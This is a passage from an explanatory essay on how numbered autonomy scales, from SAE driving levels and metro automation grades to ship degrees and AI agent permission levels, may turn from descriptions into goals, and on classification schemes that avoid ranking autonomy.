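A discussion of another coding ladder on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, also gives slight evidence that people read the levels as a ranking. One commenter, perhaps jokingly, called himself "a lowly level 2". Another reassured users of the lowest tier that there was "nothing wrong with it", since many people had started there. But the self-described Level 2 programmer saw no reason to move up. He was sceptical of dark factories, and asked why each company would need its own instead of buying a general one if agents could do all the programming.

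### Why most metro trains still have drivers

Urban railways have had driverless trains for more than 40 years, and most of the world's metro lines still don't use them. Engineers sort the lines into four Grades of Automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who runs the train |
| --- | --- |
| GoA1 | A driver drives, with automatic protection against mistakes |
| GoA2 | The train drives itself between stations, with a driver in the cab |
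| GoA3 | There is no driver, but a member of staff is on board |
| GoA4 | There are no staff on board |

The grades describe the division of work between staff and machines on a line. They come with no equivalent of the telecom pledge, and a transport authority can choose a grade for each line.

The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018. Two years later the world had 731 metro lines in all, according to Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*, so roughly one line in ten was at GoA4, the top grade. UITP's count doesn't show how the other lines were divided among the three lower grades. Paris had a mix of grades in 2016, with 90% of its metro network at GoA2 and Lines 1 and 14 running without drivers, according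 to its operator, RATP (2016).

One reason to stay at GoA2 is that it already provides much of the benefit. A computer can keep trains closer together and more regular while a driver sits in the cab. RATP's *Metro and RER increasing passenger capacity and safety* describes how the company is using digital controls to shorten the intervals between trains on its manually driven lines, so these lines can improve without reaching the top grade.

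Automating an old line further can require new trains, new signals and platform doors, all installed while passengers use the line. RATP finished converting Line 1 in 2012, more than a century after it opened.

Removing the driver also saves less in wages per passenger on a train than in a taxi. If a driver costs 60 euros an hour, removing the driver saves 10 cents per passenger for each hour of travel on a train carrying 600 people, compared with 60 euros in a taxi carrying one. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968, and they still have a person in the cab.

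UITP recommends full automation (GoA4), the top grade, for new metro lines. In its 2020 report, it expected the length of GoA4 line to triple to about 3,080 kilometres by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan. The actual figure was 1,686 kilometres, or 9% of the world's metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. UITP now thinks the total could pass 3,400 kilometres by 2030.

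So a numbered scale with full automation at the top can exist for decades while most of an industry stays at lower levels. This is only partly reassuring about AI agents, because a programmer can move up a level immediately by no longer reading the code an agent writes, while a metro operator may have to rebuild its platforms to move up a grade.

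## How could a description become a goal, and is there proof that it does?

The metro grades show that a numbered scale becomes a goal only if something leads its readers to change what they build. This could plausibly happen in several ways, and some of the best evidence for them comes from printers, law schools, microchips and stock options.

### Higher numbers look better

Shoppers often know little about a product except its name, which may contain a number. Gunasti and Ross (2010), in *How and When Alphanumeric Brand Names Affect Consumer Preferences*, tested whether the number alone affects what people choose. They asked 51 students to choose between two digital cameras of the same brand. Each camera was better in one respect, and the researchers told the students that everything else, including the price, was identical. When one of the cameras had the higher model number, 64% of students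 chose it, compared with only 31% when it had the lower number. The results for a copying machine were similar, at 55% and 23%.

In another experiment, 74 students with a chance to win a printer chose which of two they wanted. They saw sample pages from both, and one printer was visibly worse. When the labels were just "Option 1" and "Option 2", 23% chose the worse printer. When the researchers called the worse printer the HP 530 and the better one the HP 210, 53% chose the worse one. Another group first looked at Dell and Epson printers whose model numbers rose with quality, and 78% of them chose the worse HP.

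The increase from 53% to 78% is statistically weak because each group had only about 25 people. But it suggests that people learn from one numbered scale how to read the next. If so, someone who already knows the driving levels may bring the same expectations to a scale for AI agents.

Higher numbers don't always make a product more appealing. Model numbers made no difference to which jeans the students chose, and Gunasti and Ross list sunscreen as a product whose number people match to their needs. SAE International would presumably like people to read its levels the way they read sunscreen numbers. But the students did prefer higher numbers for holograms, a product they knew nothing about.

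Students who enjoy thinking hard relied less on the simple rule that higher is better, but they were more likely to use the number to guess at missing facts. A driving level leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know, such as how fast the car can go by itself and how often it crashes, so even a careful buyer might rely on the level to guess the rest.

These experiments support the ranking reading, at least for shoppers. They are much weaker evidence about the people who build things. A carmaker knows far more about its own system than a student knows about holograms, and it is unlikely to be fooled by a number it assigned. It might still try to raise the number if it expects that to impress customers or investors.

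### People respond to being ranked

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because somebody is classifying or measuring them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks every year, for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They held well over a hundred long interviews with deans, professors and other staff about what the rankings had changed.

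Schools had moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into brochures for the people who answer the magazine's reputation survey. Admissions officers gave test scores more weight. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, because the ranking formula counted employment. Some schools analyzed the formula to find which numbers they could control, then set targets for them.

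Many of the deans thought the rankings were a poor guide to a law school's quality, but they acted on them anyway because applicants and employers did. In the same way, a company could aim for an autonomy level that nobody there thinks is a good goal.

Espeland and Sauder explain these changes partly as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that slips in the rankings attracts weaker applicants the next year, which helps to justify its lower place. They also point to "commensuration", or turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. For example, a school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties is reduced to its rank of 90. Autonomy levels similarly put an airport shuttle and a city taxi in the same category.

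In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster looked at admissions figures instead of interviews and found that a school's rank affected the decisions students and schools made about each other. For some schools, the resulting change in the student body affected their later rank.

This is good evidence, though Espeland and Sauder had no comparison group of similar but unranked law schools. Their interviewees described particular decisions and gave the rankings as the reason. Interviews like these with engineers at carmakers would be very useful.

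Law schools are under much more pressure from their rankings than carmakers are from the driving levels. The magazine ranks a school whether the school likes it or not, and one school can rise only if another falls. A carmaker assigns its own level based on what it designed the system to do, and every carmaker could be at Level 4 at once. Telecom operators are more like law schools now that outsiders audit their levels, so reactivity should be stronger among them than among carmakers.

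### A promise becomes a requirement

A goal can also spread because people expect others to pursue it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises about a technology turn into requirements. After somebody promises that a technology will be important, funders and companies translate the promise into specific things that engineers must achieve by a deadline. They then judge progress by whether the engineers achieve them, and treat a missed deadline as failure.

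Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip followed this process in membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. At conferences and in interviews, people asked what Shell was planning, what innovation programmes Japan had and how far companies in California had got. Nobody wanted to be left behind, so companies started research programmes, and each new programme gave other companies another reason to start one. One person told Van Lente that membrane technology must be worth taking into account, since somebody from a university was writing its history.

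Autonomy levels provide ready-made milestones, which could make it easier to turn hope or the fear of falling behind into a target, though the levels wouldn't create either feeling. "Self-driving cars" is too vague for a ministry to put in a plan, so it can write "Level 3 on motorways by 2020" instead.

### The chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is probably the best example of a prediction that became a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, studied the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. From five data points, he inferred that this number was doubling every year, and he predicted that it would keep doing so for ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling about every two years, which multiplies the number by about 32 over a decade instead of 1,024.

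Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law seems so accurate partly because people kept revising it. It first applied to whichever chips were cheapest per component. By the early 1980s it applied to memory chips, and later people extended it to processor speed too. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted Moore's graph in two widely read articles without explaining that Moore had left out chips that fell well short of what was possible, so readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

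Moore doubted that anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast, which was then still mainly a description. By the 1990s it had clearly become a goal. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, explains that Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and machines for each new generation of chips. Moore and his associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and set up a national roadmap, then an international one, to coordinate everyone's work.

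A published roadmap might work by giving companies a shared date to plan around. Suppose a new chip needs a printing machine from one company and a light-sensitive chemical from another. If the chemical is a year late, nobody can make the chip, and the machine's maker has spent its money a year too early. Each company therefore wants to be ready when the other is, and any feasible date will do as long as both believe in it.

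Lécuyer goes further and describes Moore's law as a tool Moore designed, partly to sell chips and beat Intel's competitors. This is hard to reconcile with Mollick's account, in which Moore revised his forecast casually and didn't think it mattered much. Perhaps Moore's attitude changed as the law became famous. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying he grew more relaxed about the name when the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

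Even here, there is a rival explanation. Mollick thinks foreign competition played a critical part in keeping up the pace from the late 1970s. Memory chips from different companies were close substitutes, so buyers cared mainly about price, and a company that fell behind would lose customers. That would have pushed chipmakers to keep improving even without Moore's law.

ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a volume of the chip industry's international roadmap, also has a disclaimer on its title page that the roadmap is for "technology assessment only" and takes no account of commercial considerations about individual products. The industry still used the roadmap to set the pace of its work, so SAE International's disclaimer about the order of deployment is not much evidence that nobody plans by the levels.

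But the driving levels should be a weaker guide than Moore's law. They have no dates, and they don't measure something nearly every customer wants, as Moore's law did with cheaper components. A carmaker also depends less than a chipmaker on everyone else being ready at the same moment, although it does need lawmakers and insurers. If the levels coordinate anybody, it is probably governments deciding when to change the law and what research to fund.

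### When the number stops measuring

Chip names are also an example of what can happen to a number once everyone expects it to keep moving. Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), which used to match a real feature of the chip. The lengths in the names have kept shrinking, but most critical features of a "7-nanometre" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres.

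In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, stated the problem more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

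U.S. News used to count only full-time students when it used a law school's median test score. Suppose a school has nine full-time students, whose scores go up in twos from 150 to 166, so the median is 158. If the school moves the two with the lowest scores to a part-time programme, the median rises to 160. The school has improved its score while teaching the same nine people, and some real schools did much the same thing.

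Goodhart's law implies that a company with a target will find the easiest way to reach it, which may or may not involve more autonomy. If a level depends on what the manufacturer intended, the easiest way may be to put an ambitious label on a prototype without changing how it drives. But if a score depends on how many steps need a person, the easiest way may be to remove the person, which allows the system more autonomy without making it more capable. Scales that count human involvement therefore seem riskier as targets than scales that record design intent, even though they are harder to fake.

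### An empty place at the top

Most autonomy scales end in a level that few or no existing systems have reached. A named but empty level might attract people who want to build the first system to reach it.

A gap in the periodic table can guide a search, but a discovery that fills the gap isn't proof that it did. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted what the missing elements would be like. Chemists discovered three of them within 15 years, but they weren't looking for the elements he had predicted. A gap did guide the search for hafnium, element 72. Niels Bohr's theory implied that the missing element should resemble zirconium, so in 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy looked for it in zirconium ores and found it.

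Plans for autonomous systems give only modest support to the idea that an empty top level becomes a goal. China's vehicle roadmap has Level 5 cars entering the market by 2040. But Toyota, Lucid, Mercedes and the telecom operators name Level 4 as their goal, although the vehicle and telecom scales both go up to 5. If companies were drawn mainly to the empty top level, more of them would be aiming for Level 5.

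Level 5 might still have an indirect effect by making Level 4 look moderate, just as the most expensive wine on a list may make the second most expensive seem more reasonable to diners who would never order the top one. The German scheme had nothing above what SAE calls Level 4, so it would not have had this effect.

### Used, or self-fulfilling?

Showing that people use a description does not prove that it changed the world. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, separates the steps from one to the other. He calls a theory performative if it does things instead of only describing them, and his main example is the theory of options. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what an option ought to cost, and traders in Chicago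 were soon using it.

MacKenzie distinguishes four possibilities, which have rough equivalents for autonomy levels:

| Type of performativity | What it means | Equivalent for autonomy levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | People use the theory | Toyota describes its plans in levels |
| Effective | Using it makes a difference | Toyota builds something that it otherwise wouldn't have |
| Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) | Using it makes the world more like the theory | Carmakers design cars to fit the levels and climb them in order |
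| Counterperformative | Using it makes the world less like the theory | Carmakers respond to the levels by building cars that the levels describe badly |

For options, researchers can check whether market prices came to fit the theory. The formula requires an estimate of how much the share price will fluctuate, which nobody can look up, but researchers can work backward from an option's market price to the fluctuation that would justify it. If the formula is right, this calculation should produce the same figure for all options on the same share that expire on the same day. In the early years of the Chicago options exchange, the figures often differed. By the mid-1980s they nearly matched, and after the stock market crash of October 1987 they diverged again.

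Generic performativity is very easy to establish. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets, unlike Halley's Comet, exist only because people act in certain ways, so it is trivially true that people "perform" them. Most documents that mention autonomy levels, including most roadmaps, are evidence only of this generic kind. A much stronger claim, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, is that any formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. The failure of Level 3 cars to find many buyers counts against that claim, because governments and carmakers had backed them for years.

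The driving levels may even have been counterperformative. Regulation and liability gave carmakers reasons to stay at Level 2 while their systems took over more of the driving, so Level 2 now covers a very wide range of cars. The levels describe these cars less well than they described the cars of 2014, partly because of how people acted on the levels.

*Performativity*, a philosophical critique of MacKenzie, objects that the term blurs the difference between causing something and constituting it. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, her words are part of getting married, not a cause of it. Similarly, a manufacturer can make its prototype Level 4 by intending it to be Level 4. The standard is part of what makes the prototype Level 4, but it need not have caused anyone to build a different car.

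### Would it have happened anyway?

Companies may be automating because wages are high, competitors are doing it and the technology has improved. On this view, they use level numbers to describe what they would have done anyway. The cases are mixed:

| Case | Relevant fact | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early driverless cars | Engineers raced them across a desert in 2005, before the driving levels existed | The rival explanation |
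| Robotaxis | Waymo never sold Level 2 or 3 cars, and driverless taxis save wages | The rival explanation |
| Level 3 cars | Mercedes and BMW retreated from a level when it had little practical use | The rival explanation |
| Metros | Most lines keep drivers, whose wages cost little per passenger | The rival explanation |
| Claude Code | Users gave it more independence with no sign that they were aiming for a level | The rival explanation |
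| Military drones | The Defense Science Board judged that levels had distorted designs | An effect of levels |
| European research | The EU required applicants for some funding to focus on Level 3 | An effect of levels, at least on proposals |
| American state law | Regulation in many states began above Level 2 | An effect of levels, but toward keeping the driver |
| Telecom networks | Operators turn gaps between their score and Level 4 into requirements for suppliers | Some of both |

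The rival explanation better predicts which industries remove people. Early driverless cars also show that the levels didn't start the push for autonomy, although they could have strengthened it later. The evidence that levels have an effect is strongest where somebody attached money, duties or a formal procedure to a particular level, and much weaker where the levels were only a vocabulary.

Both explanations can be true of the same decision. Suppose a company is deciding whether to remove the last person from a process. Removing her saves S, costs C, and earns an extra benefit B because the company can announce a higher level. The company removes her if

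S − C + B > 0.

Without the levels, B would be zero. So the levels change the decision only if S − C is zero or negative and B is large enough to make up the difference. Across 200 such decisions, with S − C spread evenly from a loss of 10 million euros to a gain of 10 million, the levels would change about five if B were half a million euros.

Five out of 200 is a small effect, but in all five cases the company's other reasons for removing the person did not justify the cost. Any extra autonomy will therefore tend to be where the ordinary business reasons for it are weakest. It may still be good for society, since a driverless shuttle can lose money and still greatly help people who can't drive. B can also be negative. If a higher level brings new legal duties, the company will keep some people in place whom it would otherwise have removed.

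### A test that could settle it

None of the cases in the table compares people who planned with levels to similar people who planned without them. An experiment could make that comparison, preferably with people who make real funding decisions, since students choosing printers have much less at stake.

Suppose a public research funder asks its reviewers to choose between two projects. One would turn a Level 2 motorway system into a Level 3 system. The other would keep it at Level 2 but make it work in heavy rain and prevent more crashes. The funder gives every reviewer the same technical facts and randomly assigns one of four versions of the proposals:

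| Version | What the reviewer sees | What a comparison would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Levels 0 to 5, with numbers | |
| B | The same levels without Level 5 | A against B: the effect of a higher level that is still empty |
| C | The same six categories, with names but no numbers | A against C: the effect of the numbers |
| D | A description of what the person has to do, with no categories | C against D: the effect of having categories at all |

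If half of the reviewers would choose the Level 3 project without numbers and 60% would choose it with them, the funder would need a fairly large sample to detect the difference. For the usual standard of significance and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of reviewers in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two proportions. With 0.5 and 0.6, n is about 385, or 1,540 reviewers for all four versions. An effect half as large would require about four times as many. Few funders have that many experts on cars, but several could pool their reviews, or a single funder could run only versions A and C.

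A difference between A and C would show that numbers affect what people choose to fund. To find out whether numbers also affect what engineers build, the funder would have to let the reviews decide real grants and follow the projects for several years. If the results were the same with and without numbers, that would be strong evidence that numbering doesn't mislead the people who allocate money.

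Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss an effect on the whole industry. Reviewers who see no levels still work in a world where suppliers, ministries and rival companies plan by them, and the chip industry's roadmap mattered because everyone used it at once. To measure an industry-wide effect, researchers would have to compare industries over time. Suppose the share of research projects that aim to remove the operator rose from 20% to 45% in the car industry after 2014, and from 20% to 35% in an industry that never adopted levels. The estimated effect of the levels would be the difference between the two increases, or 10 percentage points.

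This estimate assumes that the two industries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful for cars. Google was already spending heavily on driverless cars when SAE International published its levels, and Google's success could have drawn in competitors even without them. A fair comparison would need an industry with a similar newcomer and no numbered levels, which might be easier to find among individual countries or types of vehicle than among whole industries.

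## Can systems be classified without putting autonomy in order?

Engineers and regulators can try classifying systems without ordered levels before such an experiment is done, and several have. But categories can still be ordered without numbers. "Child, adult, pensioner" is ordered by age, so shuffling the words would lose information, as it would with the driving levels.

### Modes based on the driver's duties

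Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted categories for drivers and lawmakers, who mostly need to know what the person in the car has to do. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed five:

| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who sees to everything else | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
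| Assistive | Person | Person | Person | Ordinary cruise control |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person | Tesla's Autopilot |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person | A slow shuttle with a conductor |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | A robotaxi with no staff on board |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained test driver | Person | A prototype |

"Everything else" includes buckling children into their seats, securing the load and coping after a crash. The SAE levels cover only the driving, so they leave these jobs out. Koopman also ties legal liability to the modes. A supervising driver, for example, is responsible for safety unless the car does something that no reasonable driver could correct in time.

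J3016 lets a supervised prototype count as Level 4, a gap that Koopman's road-testing mode closes. He would probably also put any car that turns at junctions under its owner's supervision in this mode, because he thinks an untrained person can't supervise that safely. By that rule, the system Mercedes now sells in place of Drive Pilot would seem to count as a prototype. Koopman's modes therefore include a judgement about safety, which the SAE committee deliberately avoided making.

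They also have an order. Three duties that could each fall to a person or a vehicle make eight combinations, and the first four rows show four of these, with the vehicle taking over one more duty in each row. Only road testing falls outside this order.

Koopman began *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, published by PAVE, a campaign that educates the public about automated vehicles, by telling readers that higher SAE numbers mean "more capable" technology. That is close to the reading that SAE International rejects. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* is more careful, stating that higher numbers mean more control authority and "not necessarily higher levels of safety". Car buyers can easily slip into ranking the levels, since even Koopman, one of their best-informed critics, did so.

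He has also proposed a shorter list of driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing, according to autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels*. But when he wanted to influence legislation, he went back to the levels. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he suggested defining Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at a junction or take a motorway exit, and regulating it like Level 3. He still denied that the levels were a path for deployment, but from the bills he had seen, he judged that defining Level 2+ this way and regulating it like Level 3 was the most urgent and practical way to improve oversight.

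Better names may not help much either. Researchers at MIT's AgeLab tested how well consumers understood the SAE terms and several friendlier alternatives, which brought only mixed benefits. People were best at telling the extremes apart. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* therefore classifies systems only by whether the person is "driving" or "riding". These two categories are still ordered by autonomy, but there are no intermediate levels between them.

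### What the vehicle needs in order to work

Another approach classifies vehicles by the conditions they depend on, including roads, weather, speed, lane markings, radio links and the behaviour of cyclists and pedestrians. A robotaxi in city traffic and a shuttle on a fenced site are both Level 4, but a town council choosing between them would have to plan for different things. It would want to know whether the junctions need rebuilding, who would pay, and whether the vehicle is ready for passengers or still on trial.

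Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, turned the most important conditions into a short code, simple enough for journalists and regulators as well as engineers. One of their examples reads as follows:

| Part of the code | Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | US | United States |
| Other road users | Star | Anyone, including pedestrians |
| Roads | H+ | Motorways, with their slip roads, service areas and roadworks |
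| Weather and light | NR | Day and night, dry or wet, but no ice, snow or fog |
| Speed | v3 | Below 60 km/h |
| Anything else | None | No further requirements |

Many pairs of vehicles have no ranking under this code. A shuttle that handles any street at 25 km/h and a car that handles only motorways at 130 km/h can each go where the other can't. One vehicle still ranks above another when it can do everything the other can and more, but a buyer would usually want to know that.

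Betz and colleagues then put the SAE level in front of the code, which until then had no levels. They think the levels explain too little to the public, but lawyers already use them to determine who is responsible. They also added a readiness scale modelled on NASA's, which runs from a basic principle at 1 to a system proven in flight at 9. The readiness scale is explicitly a ranking, and a sensible one. A developer can move up it without removing the driver, for example by taking a Level 2 feature from simulation to public roads.

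### The Pentagon's three views

When the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, its task force proposed that the officials who manage and buy unmanned systems instead examine every design from three perspectives.

A classification that doesn't put autonomy in order could start with who does which job at each level of command. For example, one person steers the drone and points its camera, a section leader plans for several drones, and a mission commander judges the whole situation. A designer can give each of these jobs to a person, a computer or both. The classification could then describe how this division changes during a mission. Software might fly the planned route, let people decide what to do when a new target appears, and then land the drone by itself.

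Finally, they would ask what the design gives up. The task force listed five trade-offs that often dominate how well a system performs in the field:

| What the designer has to balance | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The best result in expected conditions against coping with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Quick planning against thorough planning | It gets locked into the wrong plan |
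| Central control against control spread across the ranks | Coordination costs too much |
| The local picture against the whole picture | People drown in data and decide slowly |
| Short-term goals against long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

Designers make these trade-offs whether or not they notice them. The task force wanted them written into the requirements so that people would know about them before using a system in combat.

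The three views contain no ordered levels of autonomy, and no single figure sums them up. But the task force also colour-coded a chart of the jobs a computer might do. Orange marked technology that was proven but underused, and red marked technology that was not yet good enough to trust. A programme manager could easily treat the orange items as a list of what to automate next, which would turn the chart into a roadmap toward more autonomy even without levels.

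### Two dimensions

Most of these schemes still assume that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that assumption and gives human control and automation an axis each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A digital camera |
| Low human control | A mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

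A camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. A surgical robot can let a surgeon cut more precisely than she could by hand. In both cases, the automation gives the person finer control over what she cares about.

Human control and automation sometimes conflict. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so nobody can approve it first. Shneiderman accepts this. He thinks designers should aim for high levels of both "often, but not always", and he leaves airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers to the computer.

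The conflict can also arise when speed doesn't matter. Suppose a program diagnoses patients, and a doctor with all afternoon to decide may overrule it. On any particular diagnosis, either her judgement or the program's is final. The camera doesn't have this problem because using it involves several decisions, and the photographer keeps the ones that matter to her. So Shneiderman is right about whole devices, but the old one-dimensional scale still roughly fits a single decision.

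Human control can also vary while the automation stays the same. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, distinguishes two kinds of trip on which you never need to drive. On one you may drive if you like, and on the other you aren't allowed to. The car does as much in both cases, but a passenger who enjoys driving, or who doesn't trust the car in snow, would care a great deal about the difference.

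Shneiderman openly intends his framework to change what designers build. It places the best designs for most difficult tasks in one corner, which designers can aim for. He also warns of dangers at the edges, where there is too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had too much automation of the wrong kind, since pilots weren't trained to override a system that the manual didn't mention. A train has too much human control if its driver can take a bend at any speed.

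He also thinks the underlying message of the four-function model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is that full automation is the goal, though the model allows a designer to leave any function to people. His reading shows how readily people assume that a taxonomy favors more automation.

### Britain's single line

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, uses a single threshold instead of ranked levels. A vehicle counts as self-driving if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or the road in order to step in immediately. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

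The second half of the test is the main difference from J3016. The maker's intention settles an SAE level, but under the Act ministers must also authorise the vehicle. The safety principles they apply must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car can pass it on motorways and fail it in towns.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, had recommended this approach in 2022. They found the SAE levels useful as a vocabulary for engineers but did not want them as a legal test. The main question for a court is whether the person in the driving seat can be prosecuted for how the car drives. That question needs a clear yes or no from a public authority, not from the manufacturer.

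Level 3 shows why J3016's levels don't match the British test. As Koopman reads J3016, a Level 3 driver may have to step in after a failure even if the car gives no warning, while some companies use "Level 3" for cars that can stop safely by themselves. A feature that relied on the driver to notice the failure would probably not pass the British test, but one that stopped safely by itself might. A law written around "Level 3" would have accepted both or rejected both.

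The Act still puts systems in some order. It distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge", who sits in the car and takes over after a clear request, from features that don't need one. With ordinary driving, that makes three steps, each with fewer duties for the person in the car. The user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives but is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, much as in Koopman's automated mode.

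A single line can also become a target. Ministers can reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, so crossing the line will be worth money. But a company that aims for it has to make the car safe enough to be authorised. The weakness is that a carmaker can stay just below the line and leave its customers legally responsible as drivers, as it can in the American states that began regulating above Level 2.

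### The four degrees of ship autonomy

Shipping has tried both kinds of scheme. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, was checking which of its rules would obstruct autonomous ships, and it listed four degrees of autonomy to help with the job:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Crew on board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The crew, with some automated processes | Yes |
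| Two | People in another place | Yes, and they can take over |
| Three | People in another place | No |
| Four | The ship's own system, which makes the decisions | Not specified |

The IMO described the list as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. It had a better case for this than the SAE committee did, because a higher degree can mean less autonomy. Someone on land controls a degree-three ship at all times, while a degree-one ship may run some of its processes unsupervised. Still, the IMO numbered the degrees from one to four and put "fully autonomous" last.

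In 2021 the IMO still expected to write a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". It adopted a code in May 2026, and the text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The definitions, the rules on how a ship operates and the form that records its arrangements use "modes of operation" instead of the degrees. These modes depend on whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether there are people on board.

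Each ship carries a record with a table for every phase of its voyage. An owner might fill in part of it like this:

| Phase | Function | Who does it, and where | Who supervises, and where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving harbour | Navigation | Officer, on board | Master, on board |
| Leaving harbour | Running the engines | Software, on board | Engineer, on land |
| Open sea | Navigation | Software, on board | Remote operator, on land |
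| Open sea | Running the engines | Software, on board | Engineer, on land |

No single degree of autonomy could describe this ship. The record shows jobs divided between people and computers, with the division changing along the way, which is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted. The code also splits control into the same four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used, from gathering information to acting.

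The code also requires a minimum of human control in every mode. Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, and the people responsible must always be able and ready to take over from the software. The master need not be on board (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

The definition of an autonomous ship retains a trace of the old idea, since it covers ships that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". The IMO created the degrees to review its own rules, but within eight years others were using them outside the code. According to West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice from a ship insurer, shipowners may now have to state a vessel's "degree of autonomy" on declarations. This confuses the owners of conventional ships, because the degrees weren't designed for them.

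The code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, so governments have several years to find out whether the records work.

### What it costs to give up the ladder

Suppose a ship's record covers seven functions in three phases of the voyage. It would have 21 entries, each listing the person or program that acts, the one that supervises, and where both are located. A harbour master would learn much more about the ship from this record than from a single degree of autonomy, but it is too long for people to remember or newspapers to print. Even SAE International's far shorter "usage specification" was never widely adopted.

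Systems also become harder to compare. If software navigates one ship at sea and moors another in port, neither is more autonomous, and the better choice depends on what the owner needs. This helps someone buying a single ship, because they have to consider what the automation is for. An insurer pricing cover for a thousand ships may not have time to consider that, which is presumably why forms end up recording a degree of autonomy.

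Rules without levels also need more officials. A legislature can attach a duty to Level 3 in one sentence. By contrast, under the IMO's code, the country where a ship is registered has to take it through design, testing and final approval. Its officials must study a risk assessment, a summary of who does which task, and a list of every departure from the usual rules. If the owner adds a second ship to the same control room, they may have to review the arrangement again. This process makes sense for cargo ships, which are few and expensive. It would be impractical for software agents that developers change every week, unless officials could automate most of the checking. Britain compromises by putting one line in the statute and leaving the details to each authorisation.

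Readers can still turn an unordered classification into a ranking. A shipowner could count the functions marked "software" and announce that 14 of 21 are now autonomous, up from 9 last year. Steering across an ocean would count the same as watching a fuel gauge, and the total would rise whenever the owner replaced a person with software, whether or not the ship improved.

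## Can levels be kept without making the top one the goal?

If a shipowner can turn even an unordered record into a score, removing levels won't stop people from ranking systems. The alternative is to keep the levels but make moving up require more evidence, cost more or depend on somebody else's decision.

### Rating an agent high and holding it lower

The two scales that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, one for capability (C) and one for permission (A), look like this:

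| | C: what the agent can do | A: what the company lets it do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Give a result when somebody calls it | Single tasks on request ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people carry out everything ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, if people can approve or undo what it does ("eyes on") |
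| 4 | Work out all the steps from a goal | Run whole workflows within limits that people fix beforehand ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run an entire operation | Make decisions under a policy, with nobody following the steps ("mind off") |

An agent's A number can't be higher than its C number.

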